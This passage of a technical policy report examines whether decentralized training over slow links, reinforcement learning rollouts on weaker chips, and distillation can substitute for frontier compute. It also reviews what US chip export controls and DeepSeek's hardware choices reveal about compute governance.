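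Wider models suit this method better. Epoch AI explains that as a model's layers widen, the arithmetic grows with the square of the width, while the activations grow only in proportion to it. Each machine therefore does more computation for every byte it sends, provided it has enough memory for the wider layers.

### What fewer exchanges cost in learning

Replicas that train alone drift apart, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. Charles and colleagues measured this effect on models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They used the same amount of text for every method and had the replicas exchange updates every 30 steps.

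With eight replicas, DiLoCo's error was 3.9 percent higher than that of ordinary training for the smallest model and 1.1 percent higher for the largest. With two replicas, DiLoCo did slightly better than ordinary training at 2.4 billion, 4 billion and 10 billion parameters.

Error falls slowly as models grow, so making up even a 1 percent difference takes considerably more compute. At 2.4 billion parameters, training with eight replicas gave about 1.5 percent more error than training with one. By the scaling rule in the same paper, making up that difference would take a model 16 percent larger, trained on 16 percent more text, or about 1.35 times the compute. For the model with 550 million parameters, it would take about 1.5 times the compute.

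Epoch AI also derives from these experiments that training with eight replicas instead of one takes 1.5 times the compute. It then assumes that the compute needed keeps rising by half with every eightfold increase in replicas, which gives about six times the compute for 10,000 replicas. This extrapolates to more than a thousand times the largest number of replicas in the experiments.

The true penalty could be lower, because it shrank as models grew, but that trend may not continue. With four replicas, the penalty was about 0.3 percent at both 2.4 billion and 10 billion parameters. The researchers had predicted the settings for the larger model instead of tuning them, so better settings might have reduced its penalty.

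In later work with eight replicas, Douillard and colleagues matched ordinary training on text and image tests with dense models of up to 9 billion parameters. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on the text tests with their method and 70.1 with ordinary training. Increasing the number of replicas to 16 made a small model slightly worse.

By a rough calculation, DeepSeek-V3 would have taken about 13 years to train on 336,000 gaming cards in separate homes, arranged as 1,000 replicas. Each step would have included 18 minutes of sending gradients and 11 minutes of sending tokens to their experts. Combining 100 local steps with 4-bit updates would cut the gradient time to less than 3 seconds per step.

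Local steps don't shorten the 11 minutes spent sending tokens to their experts, because this has to happen in every step. If developers could compress this traffic a hundredfold, as Pluralis did with the activations of a different kind of model, sending it would take about 7 seconds. Delays of 50 milliseconds per message would add about 12 seconds. The run would then take about two months, about as long as DeepSeek's own, but would use 164 gaming cards for every H800. By Epoch AI's extrapolation, training with 1,000 replicas would also need almost four times the compute to reach the same quality, which would extend the run to seven or eight months.

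The cards would spend most of that time waiting. Low-communication methods could therefore make it possible to finish a run that would otherwise never finish in time, but the run would be extremely wasteful. They waste much less when each replica is a group of strong chips with fast links inside it. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models such groups and estimates that the hardware for training at 10²⁵ FLOP over 100-megabit links would cost about three times as much as for training in one place.

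### The runs and their hardware

The best-known early run was INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect completed in 2024 with DiLoCo and 8-bit updates. Covenant-72B followed in March 2026. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists three runs on the company's system. The table also includes a test of Decoupled DiLoCo across the United States, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026).

| Run | Parameters and text | Training compute (FLOP) | Hardware | Links |
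|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion, 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²² | Up to 112 H100s | Internet |
| Node0-7.5B, September 2025 | 7.5 billion, 37 billion tokens | 1.6 × 10²¹ | Over 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs | Internet, from 80 Mbps |
| Covenant-72B, March 2026 | 72 billion, 1.1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to 20 groups, each with at least eight B200s | Internet, 110 Mbps up and 500 Mbps down |
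| Decoupled DiLoCo test, April 2026 | 12 billion, amount of text not given | Not given | Google's TPUs in four regions | 2–5 Gbps between regions |
| Pluralis-8B, May 2026 | 8 billion, 532 billion tokens | 2.6 × 10²² | Home GPUs and cloud servers | Internet |
| Pluralis-13B, September 2026 | 13 billion, 62 billion tokens | 4.9 × 10²¹ | Home GPUs and cloud servers | Internet |

Except for INTELLECT-1, the compute figures follow from the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

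Models trained over slow links have improved a great deal since INTELLECT-1. Lidin and colleagues tested several models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25 percent. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 percent, less than Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent, slightly more than the 65.6 percent of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which Meta had trained on almost twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6 percent, less than the 84.3 percent of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

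The models were trained on different data, so these scores don't isolate the effect of slow links, but they make a very large effect unlikely at 20 replicas. However, Llama 2 dates from 2023, and a model that matches it in 2026 is far behind the frontier.

Communication also took up little of Covenant-72B's training time. In each round, the groups computed for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates for 70 seconds, so they spent 94.5 percent of the time computing, compared with 82 percent for INTELLECT-1.

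However, the reported 70 seconds don't fit the link speeds that Lidin and colleagues state. A compressed update for 72 billion weights is about 2 GB, which takes 143 seconds to upload at 110 megabits per second. Downloading 19 such updates at 500 megabits per second takes another ten minutes. At those speeds, the groups would have computed only about 62 percent of the time. The reported time would roughly fit if the speed limits applied to each GPU rather than to each group of eight.

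Covenant-72B used slow links between groups of powerful chips. Each group had eight B200s with fast links to one another and about 1,440 GB of memory in total, enough for the model's entire training state. INTELLECT-1 likewise used servers of H100s, then among the best chips available. These runs show that developers can join separate servers of leading-edge chips over the internet, but they do not show that gaming cards could do the same work.

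The four-region test of Decoupled DiLoCo also used data-center chips. Douillard reports that it ran more than 20 times as fast as conventional training over the same network. The technical paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large conventional run would have arranged more bandwidth. The paper reports the test's speed but not the quality of the resulting model.

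A separate experiment ran four replicas of a 2-billion-parameter model on Google's TPU v6e chips and four on its TPU v5p chips. The slowest replica was 18 percent slower than the fastest, and the researchers added another 10 percent of artificial variation. When the system didn't wait for slow replicas, its average text score was 55.3, compared with 54.4 when every replica waited. Its average image score was 37.0, compared with 37.6.

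This is good evidence that a company can use an older generation of data-center chips alongside a newer one. It is weaker evidence for chips that differ a lot, because the researchers adjusted the number of chips in each replica to compensate for differences in memory. Weak chips can contribute if enough of them share a replica over fast links.

Only the Pluralis runs tested weak chips and slow links together, and they were much smaller. Node0-7.5B used a three-hundredth of Covenant-72B's compute. Pluralis-8B was larger, but Pluralis reported during the run that it was providing 92 percent of the computing power itself. The whole network's peak speed was 28,420 teraFLOPS, about the same as 29 H100s.

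That network processed 63 percent as many tokens per unit of peak arithmetic as a server with eight H100s. This is a modest loss for such unreliable hardware, although the company's own machines were probably more reliable than volunteers' machines. The report from that stage of the run included no benchmark scores, so it isn't clear how much the compression reduced quality.

### Data centers joined by fiber

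AI companies also train across distant sites, but with much faster links. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data centers, and NVIDIA tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two sites 1,000 kilometers apart. Microsoft plans to connect large data centers in different regions for the same purpose.

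The reason to spread a training run over many sites is that a few hundred megawatts of electricity in each of many places can be easier to find than 10 gigawatts in one. Epoch AI worked out a plan for a 10-gigawatt run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The run would train a model with 72 trillion parameters and use 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days.

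The sites would exchange full gradients after every batch. A batch would hold 1.1 billion tokens and take just under 5 seconds to process. To finish the exchange within a quarter of a second, neighboring sites would need links of 6 petabits per second, the combined capacity of 100 million home connections. Light takes about 24 milliseconds to travel the whole length of the fiber, so distance would hardly slow the run.

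The network would cost about $410 million, compared with about $90 billion to build the data centers and another $150 billion for the servers. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer large single sites where they can get the power, because a network of sites is harder to run and needs permits in many places. The batch size is extrapolated from much smaller runs, and if it is too high, the links would have to be faster.

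A company that can afford this many leading-edge chips can therefore also afford to connect them, and has little need for DiLoCo's approximations except to cope with failures or use spare capacity. Volunteers can't afford such connections, because a dedicated line would cost a participant with one gaming card far more than the card itself.

### How much computing power networks can gather

In December 2025, Epoch AI concluded that training over the internet could overcome limited bandwidth. INTELLECT-1 had reduced communication using only local steps and 8-bit updates, and stronger compression and streaming left room for much larger models. Epoch AI saw computing power as the real limit and thought decentralized projects were unlikely to gather enough to reach the frontier this decade.

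The largest decentralized pretraining runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier models, such as xAI's Grok 4. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in five and a half years.

Epoch AI doubted that training over slow links could keep growing so fast, and looked at two earlier networks to estimate how large such a network might become. One of them, Folding@home, uses volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins move, and peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A network of that speed could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training in 100 days, which is similar to the amount used for GPT-4 and about 1/25 of the amount used for Grok 4.

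Bitcoin is a more hopeful comparison because it pays people to contribute computing power. Miners have invested about $30 billion in specialized machines. Those machines can't train AI models, but the same money spent on AI hardware would pay for roughly a one-gigawatt site, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

In *Decentralized Training Looms*, a post on Pluralis's website, Long (2024) is more optimistic about Bitcoin. Long compares electricity instead of money and puts the network's average consumption at about 17 gigawatts, far more than any AI company used at the time. Money is the better basis for comparison, because AI accelerators cost much more per watt than Bitcoin machines, and 17 gigawatts of them would cost many times what miners have spent.

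Gaming cards would need a very large network too. Pluralis-8B ran at about 20 percent of its hardware's peak speed. At that rate, matching Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would take about 1.3 million RTX 5090s, which could draw more than 700 megawatts. This estimate excludes the extra compute that so many replicas would need to reach the same quality.

The runs since then don't suggest that the gap is closing. Covenant-72B was the largest decentralized pretraining run when it appeared, and it used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 had some 15 months earlier. That is growth of about fivefold a year, no faster than Epoch AI's figure for frontier runs. Pluralis's later runs were smaller. However, this trend is based on only two record runs, and a single well-funded project could change it.

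Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the training compute of Grok 4, a model from mid-2025. If the compute used in frontier runs has kept growing fivefold a year since then, the largest runs now use about 10,000 times as much as Covenant-72B did.

The network behind it may also have been slower than Epoch AI thought. Epoch AI estimated its speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times less than a frontier data center's. But the batch sizes and round times that Lidin and colleagues report imply only about 8 × 10¹⁶, even with all 20 groups taking part. That is nearly 4,000 times less than the data center's speed.

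## Work that creates capability but fits weaker hardware

Decentralized pretraining runs are still far smaller than frontier ones, but pretraining is only one way to make a model more capable. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a pretrained model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Kourabi and Patel (2026), two analysts at SemiAnalysis, report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. They present this as the best example of gains from reinforcement learning. If they are right, OpenAI added new capabilities over several generations of models without pretraining a new base model. Most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into running the model, which weaker hardware does comparatively well.

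### The reinforcement learning loop

Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026), in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, divide a reinforcement learning system into a generator, an environment and a trainer, which work in a loop:

1. The generator runs the current model on a set of tasks. It produces a group of attempts at each task, called rollouts, usually 8 or 16.
2. The environment scores each rollout, for example by running the model's code against a set of tests.
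3. The trainer compares each score with the group's average. It adjusts the weights to make above-average rollouts more likely and below-average ones less likely.
4. The trainer sends the new weights to the generator.

Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts pass, and a pass scores 1. The average is 0.25, so each passing rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 and each failing one gets −0.25. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. In one of Chen and colleagues' runs, all rollouts passed on 55 percent of the tasks.

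The generator and the trainer need different hardware. The trainer does ordinary training, while the generator only does inference, so its replicas can work independently. According to *SortedRL* (2026), memory bandwidth is the main limit on the replicas' speed, as in other decoding.

Rollouts also go out of date. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains that pretraining can use stored text, but each reinforcement learning update changes the model, so the generator has to keep producing new rollouts.

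### How much of the computing goes to rollouts

In practice, rollouts occupy most of the chips, even though training on a token takes three times as much arithmetic as generating it. This is because decode leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle and developers discard many of the rollouts they generate.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a trillion-parameter reasoning model, gives figures for a very large job. The table compares that job with two of Chen and colleagues' experiments on coding tasks.

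| Run | Chips generating rollouts | Chips updating the model | Share for rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Thinking-1, largest job | 4,096 GB300s | 768 GB300s | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B | 192 H200s | 64 H200s | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 128 H200s | 128 H200s | 50% |

The lower shares in the two experiments are misleading because both were short of rollouts. The Qwen trainer could process 2.75 rollouts per second but received only 1.95, so it was idle 30 percent of the time. Keeping it busy would have required about 270 chips for rollouts, 81 percent of the total. The GLM-5 trainer was about five times as fast as its generator, so a balanced system would have used 83 percent of its chips for rollouts. Part of that imbalance came from tasks that were too easy to teach the model anything.

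Other sources give similar figures. *Gumbel Substitution* (Fanucci and El Hassani, 2026) cites large runs with 3.9 to 5.4 times as much inference as training, and Salesforce says that systems running both at once typically use only about 20 percent of their GPUs for training. Inference's share is lower for small models with short answers. In *EfficientRollout* (2026), rollouts took 58 to 71 percent of each step's time for a 7-billion-parameter model.

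Operators already use mixed hardware for this work. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) describes large jobs that combine several clusters and keep older chips in service alongside new ones.

### Why slow links are enough

In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the generator continues with slightly outdated weights instead of stopping after every update to wait for the new ones. This works because a correct solution is still correct if an earlier version of the model wrote it.

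The weights used to generate rollouts can't be too old. Fanucci and El Hassani show that training on another version's output teaches the model which attempts succeeded, but also pulls it towards that version. In *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025), a small model trained on rollouts up to four steps old learned as well as with fresh ones. In *ECHO-2* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026), training an 8-billion-parameter model was stable with rollouts up to six steps old but broke down at eleven.

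Song and colleagues also calculate how fast the generator must work to keep the trainer busy. Suppose the trainer uses *R* rollouts per step, takes *T* minutes per step and sends out new weights every *k* steps, and the weights take *D* minutes to arrive. The generator then has to produce at least

*kR*/(*kT* − *D*) rollouts per minute.

If each training step uses 4,096 rollouts and takes 22 minutes, and delivering new weights takes 14 minutes, sending weights after every step requires 512 rollouts per minute. Sending them every five steps requires 213, compared with 186 if delivery were instant. The slow link therefore increases the rollout hardware needed by 15 percent instead of 175 percent. In Song and colleagues' system, sending weights every five steps keeps rollouts within the six-step limit.

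Developers can also send much less data by sending the generator only the weights that changed. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99 percent of the generator's weights don't change in a single step. The trainer stores 32-bit weights, but the generator uses 16-bit copies, which change only once the updates add up to more than about 1/256 of the weight's size. Reinforcement learning updates are typically around 0.000003. For a weight of 0.01, the threshold is about 0.00004, so the 16-bit copy changes only after about 13 updates in the same direction.

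Sending only the changed values cuts each delivery for a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 GB to 140 MB, and the generator still ends up with exactly the right weights. With an update every 50 seconds, keeping the GPUs busy 90 percent of the time takes 0.2 gigabits per second instead of 20. Covenant-72B's participants had download speeds more than twice the lower figure. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports a similar hundredfold saving, and *Taking Reinforcement Learning Cross Datacenter* (Jiang, 2026) applies the same idea to checkpoints of about 500 GB. Rollouts going the other way add little traffic, since 10,000 tokens is about 40 KB of text.

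### INTELLECT-2 and later runs

INTELLECT-2 was the first reinforcement learning run to train a model with 32 billion parameters on computers spread around the world. Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and used 285,000 mathematics and coding tasks whose answers a program could check. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 separate machines contributed rollouts. A central cluster made all the updates to the model.

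In each step, the contributors generated 4,096 rollouts, 16 for each of 256 tasks. They uploaded the rollouts with proofs that they had run the right model, and validators checked a random selection. The trainer then updated the weights eight times and sent the new weights, a 62 GB file, to relay servers in pieces, so contributors could start downloading before a relay had the whole file. Delivery took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits per second.

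In the main run, a full batch of verified rollouts was ready 29 minutes after the weights were delivered. Delivery and generation together took about as long as two training steps, at about 21 minutes per step. Contributors therefore worked with weights about two steps old, and the trainer was rarely idle.

Jaghouar and colleagues report that inference took 4 to 4.5 times as much compute as training, partly because the system kept requesting rollouts until it had a full batch of groups with mixed results. This ratio is hard to accept as a count of arithmetic, because training takes three times more arithmetic per token than inference does, so contributors would have had to generate about 13 tokens for every token the trainer used. The figure may partly reflect the machines' capacity rather than the work they did.

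The gains over QwQ-32B were small. The score rose from 76.6 to 78.8 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 66.1 to 67.8 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. It hardly changed on the 2025 AIME and fell from 83.4 to 81.5 on an instruction-following test. Jaghouar and colleagues point out that QwQ-32B had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, which left less room for improvement. The run is good evidence that the loop works over the internet, but weak evidence that it can produce a much better model.

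Epoch AI notes that Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, in a central cluster. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) reports that the model scored higher on every benchmark tested than GLM-4.5 Air, which the Chinese company Z.ai had built on the same base model. That result supports reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show how well the method works on scattered hardware.

Fanucci and El Hassani's training run in October and November 2026 is better evidence of a large gain. Their 9-billion-parameter model learned from rollouts generated by 161 contributor accounts, on hardware ranging from RTX 3090 gaming cards to B200s. After 158 updates, its score rose from 17.3 to 43.6 percent on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software problems, and from 40.7 to 62.0 percent on LiveCodeBench. Some of the training tasks resembled the SWE-bench problems, so part of the SWE-bench gain may be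 specific to that kind of task.

Slow contributors didn't hold the run back. The system accepted rollouts up to 16 versions old (the average was 2.3), and the trainer spent 87 percent of its running time on updates. The bottleneck was therefore the central trainer, a single server with eight H100s or H200s. It's unclear how much gaming cards contributed, because contributors who didn't declare their hardware supplied about 77 percent of the tokens in most of the run.

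### Synthetic data and distillation

Developers can also use one model's rollouts to train another, which is called distillation. It can transfer much of a large model's ability to a small one. SYNTHETIC-2 collected its worked solutions for this purpose. In Jaghouar and colleagues' tests, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 69.9 on the 2024 AIME, compared with 78.6 for DeepSeek-R1, which has about 20 times as many parameters.

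Simple distillation mostly spreads capabilities that the teacher already has, but combining several teachers can contribute to new ones. In a conference talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Brown describes using reinforcement learning to train separate experts from one base model, then distilling them into a single model. Brown finds this generally more reliable than teaching all the skills together. Microsoft AI also trained three specialists before combining them: one for science and mathematics, one for coding, and one for helpfulness and safety. Separate groups of chips can train such specialists without exchanging data until the specialists are combined.

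Microsoft AI chose not to distill from other companies' models. It argues that imitation gives a model abilities faster but makes it harder to steer and less robust in long reinforcement learning runs.

### Small experiments

Better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Some of the experiments behind this progress are small.

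Microsoft AI tests changes to its models on a "ladder" of increasing sizes. The smallest model has 3.9 billion parameters, of which 365 million are active. Training it on 100 tokens per active parameter takes about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 1/70,000 of the compute used in the final model's main pretraining run. Four RTX 5090s could train it in about three days if they reached 40 percent of their peak speed.

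But Microsoft AI warns that the benefits of a new method often shrink as models grow, so it uses models of several sizes. A larger model on the ladder, with 6.1 billion active parameters, takes at least 2 × 10²² FLOP, about as much as the whole Pluralis-8B run. Weaker hardware can therefore help researchers find promising ideas and reject bad ones, but it is less useful for checking whether an idea works at the frontier.

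### Extra computation at the time of use

A trained model can often do more if it computes for longer. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*, a July 2026 newsletter issue, describes two settings that let GPT-5.6 Sol do this. One lets the model spend more tokens on reasoning, and the other divides a task among several subagents.

Inference compute can substitute for training compute by letting a model attempt a task many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and a program can recognize a correct answer, then *k* independent attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. When *p* is 1 percent, 100 attempts raise the chance of success to 63 percent but use 100 times the compute. When *p* is zero, more attempts don't help. How much training compute a given amount of inference compute can replace therefore depends on how close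 the model already is to solving the task.

Before reinforcement learning, Fanucci and El Hassani's model solved 28.4 percent of a set of command-line tasks on the first attempt and 36.5 percent within four attempts. After training, it solved 74.8 percent on the first attempt. As a rough comparison, four times as much inference raised the score by 8.1 percentage points, while training raised it by 46.4. The four-attempt test used slightly different settings, but that probably doesn't explain so large a gap.

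Developers can also turn expensive successes into permanent improvements by training the model on them. Reinforcement learning does this in every step.

### AI systems that do AI research

Barnett argues that models that can automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. If running more copies produced better training methods, inference hardware would help create capabilities even if it never updated a model's weights.

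Models already do some of the work of AI research, much of which is programming. Chen and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a demanding software engineering test, and that the six largest coding assistants together earn over $30 billion a year. Developers also train models to write GPU kernels, the low-level code that determines how efficiently a chip runs a model. Microsoft AI uses language models to compare and grade some rollouts, which are a model's attempts at training tasks, so inference produces part of the training signal as well as the attempts.

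This evidence is stronger for programming than for choosing what to research. Even a model with excellent ideas would have to test them, and the most important tests may need large training runs. Weaker hardware could contribute a great deal to new capabilities if most progress can come from reasoning, better code and small experiments. If large experiments are the bottleneck, more inference would mainly lengthen the queue of ideas to test.

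### What still needs strong hardware

Reinforcement learning needs a capable base model. Microsoft AI pretrained its base model on about 8,000 GB200s. More rollouts can't easily make up for a weak base model, because a model learns nothing from tasks it never solves. When Jaghouar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on an unfiltered set of mathematics problems, its scores barely improved. The scores improved significantly when they removed the problems that were too easy or too hard for the model.

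The update step has the same hardware needs as other training. Chen and colleagues used 64 H200s to update Qwen3-235B, even after moving part of the training state to main memory. At 16 bytes per weight, the full state would fill the memory of 118 RTX 5090s. Miahi and Belilovsky also reduced the traffic between separate trainers. In their largest test, it was less than a seventeenth of DiLoCo's, but each trainer still had to hold the whole model.

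Rollouts are also less tolerant of low precision than ordinary inference. Rounding makes the generator's model slightly different from the trainer's, which can destabilize learning. Microsoft AI therefore used 16 bits for both generation and training, although Chen and colleagues describe 8-bit generation as common. Fanucci and El Hassani rejected 4-bit rollouts because they differed too much from what the trainer's model would have generated. Storing Microsoft AI's model would take 61 RTX 5090s at 16 bits and 16 cards at 4 bits, not counting the cache.

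Long rollouts need even more memory. Some of Microsoft AI's run to 128,000 tokens, and the KV cache's memory needs are the main limit on generating them. When a model works through a task over many turns, most of the computation goes into reading long prompts. Microsoft AI avoids most of that computation by reusing 97 to 98 percent of the prompt from the cache, which also takes memory.

Slow generation eventually becomes a problem too. At 2.5 tokens per second, the limit for the eight internet-linked machines in the earlier example, generating 128,000 tokens takes about 14 hours. A trainer that takes 20 minutes per step would complete more than 40 steps in that time, almost four times the delay at which Song and colleagues' training broke down.

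## What restrictions on chips for China have shown

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of leading AI chips to China. Chinese developers have had to rely on stockpiles, chips that NVIDIA deliberately limited, and Chinese-made chips. The restrictions are therefore an imperfect natural experiment on whether weaker hardware substitutes better for inference than for frontier training. If it does, these developers should have moved inference to weaker chips before training. DeepSeek largely did, but slow links between chips are only one of several possible reasons.

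### The link-speed rule and the H800

The first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covered a chip only if its links to other chips carried at least 600 GB per second in total and its arithmetic score was at least 4,800. The score multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so 300 teraFLOPS at 16 bits met the threshold.

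NVIDIA could therefore keep selling a fast chip in China by slowing its links. The H800 kept the H100's 16-bit arithmetic speed, but NVIDIA cut its NVLink bandwidth from 900 to 400 GB per second. Its arithmetic score was more than three times the rule's threshold, but the slower links kept it outside the rule.

| Chip | Arithmetic score | NVLink (GB/s) | Covered by the 2022 rule | Covered by the 2023 rule |
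|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) acknowledged that some chips the earlier rule did not cover offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The new test covered data-center chips with a performance score of 4,800 or more, and weaker ones if their score was high for their size, regardless of link speed. An official quoted by Export Compliance Daily said the size criterion was meant to stop buyers from linking many smaller chips together.

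The H800 now needed a license, but Somala notes that Chinese companies had already stockpiled it.

### How DeepSeek trained on slower links

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and designed the model around the links between them. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) explains that the company avoided tensor parallelism in training because it was inefficient over the H800's slower NVLink. Each server had eight InfiniBand adapters to compensate for the lost bandwidth.

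DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four servers. When a layer's 256 experts are spread over eight servers, the eight experts for one token could otherwise all be on different servers, and the token would have to cross InfiniBand eight times. With the limit, it crosses at most four times, once per server, and NVLink carries copies to the right GPUs inside each server. This halves the worst-case traffic. Sending the experts 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers halved the traffic to them again.

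During training, up to 20 of the H800's 132 processor blocks handled communication, which left fewer for the model's arithmetic.

DeepSeek's success shows that moderately limiting the speed of links between chips, without limiting arithmetic or memory, does little to stop a capable developer. The rule also slowed NVLink, the faster of the company's two networks. Even after the cut, an H800's NVLink carried 200 GB per second in each direction, four times as much as the InfiniBand connection between servers.

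V3 is weaker evidence about frontier training, because it used only about a fifteenth of the compute of the largest run known at the time. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could have connected 16,384 GPUs, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000. The supply of chips therefore seems to have limited DeepSeek before the links between them did. V3 also provides little evidence about proposals to limit chip networking far more severely, since the H800's NVLink was still more than 25,000 times as fast as a typical home upload connection.

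The H800 doesn't show that weaker hardware suits inference better than training either, because DeepSeek used it for both. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that DeepSeek served V3 and R1 on H800 clusters, with 144 GPUs in each decode group. Slow links limited inference too. Zhao and colleagues calculated a theoretical maximum of 67 tokens per second for each user over InfiniBand, compared with about 1,200 on a GB200 rack.

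### The dispute over the H20

The 2023 rule restricted chips' arithmetic performance but not their memory or the links between them. The H20's arithmetic performance score is 2,368, just below one of the rule's thresholds, 2,400. The chip is poor at training for its price, but it can decode faster than the H100 when few users share it. Somala cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that NVIDIA made more than a million H20s in 2024, most of which probably went to China.

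In early 2025, Somala argued for a ban because inference could now create capabilities, through synthetic data and automated research, as well as use them. Somala also argued against delay, because chips become obsolete for training within a few years of sale but stay useful for inference much longer, so a late ban would leave many of them in use.

DeepSeek's chips give this argument some support. According to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek reportedly urged by Chinese authorities to train new model on Huawei*, the cluster behind R1 had 50,000 GPUs, including 30,000 H20s. The article doesn't specify which chips DeepSeek used for which work, but the H20 would have suited rollouts.

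According to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump for continued chip sales to China. Huang warned that the company would lose $5.5 billion and said the United States needed chip exports to keep its lead in AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that China would resume shipments of rare earths only if NVIDIA's sales resumed, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (SemiAnalysis, September 2025).

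A third argument is that a ban creates a market for Chinese chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security conceded in 2023 that its restrictions might give Chinese suppliers an opening. How much this matters depends on how many chips those suppliers can make. Blablová and Rahman report that Huawei made about 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while NVIDIA legally delivered around a million GPUs to China. A ban then would have left a gap that Huawei couldn't fill. The case for a ban weakens as Chinese output grows, and TrendForce later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of the newer Ascend 910C chips in 2026.

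In April 2025 the US Commerce Department required a license to export the H20 to China, which froze orders, but in July NVIDIA said it would receive licenses to resume sales. China then showed little public interest in the chip. According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis suspected that this was a tactic to get US approval for the B30A, a much more powerful NVIDIA chip.

### DeepSeek's move to Huawei chips

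After R1's success, Chinese authorities encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to an August 2025 report in the *Financial Times*. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek then ran into unstable performance, slow connections between chips and limitations in CANN, Huawei's software for programming its chips. Huawei sent engineers, but DeepSeek never completed a fully successful training run. It went back to NVIDIA chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference.

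Inference hadn't moved completely either. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Western hardware still generated most of DeepSeek's tokens in September 2025.

Chips from makers other than NVIDIA had usually lagged by months in supporting new models. When DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, several Chinese chips could run it from the first day, which TrendForce (2026) describes as a first. The South China Morning Post reported at the time that leading Chinese models still depended on US chips for training. DeepSeek also expected V4's throughput to be a problem until the second half of the year, so Chinese chips were in short supply even for inference.

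In June, Feng (2026) reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that a team had post-trained the 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, updating all of its weights. The team came from Huawei and three Shenzhen institutions, not from DeepSeek. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model's training state would take up about 26 TB, a fifth of the memory of 1,000 such chips. The work therefore shows that Ascend chips can update a very large model, but it doesn't test them at the scale of a pretraining run.

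By December, Ascend chips were serving a substantial part of DeepSeek's commercial traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had published the software it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on the Ascend 950. Over two hours, the system produced about 138 tokens per second for each request, about four times the speed at which companies typically served R1, although most of the input came from the cache. In October, SemiAnalysis's *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* had examined the partnership and benchmarked the 950PR, a version of the chip.

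DeepSeek may also start pretraining models on Huawei's Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relays a November report in STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial outlet, that cites several industry sources. According to that report, DeepSeek had so far used the chips mainly for inference.

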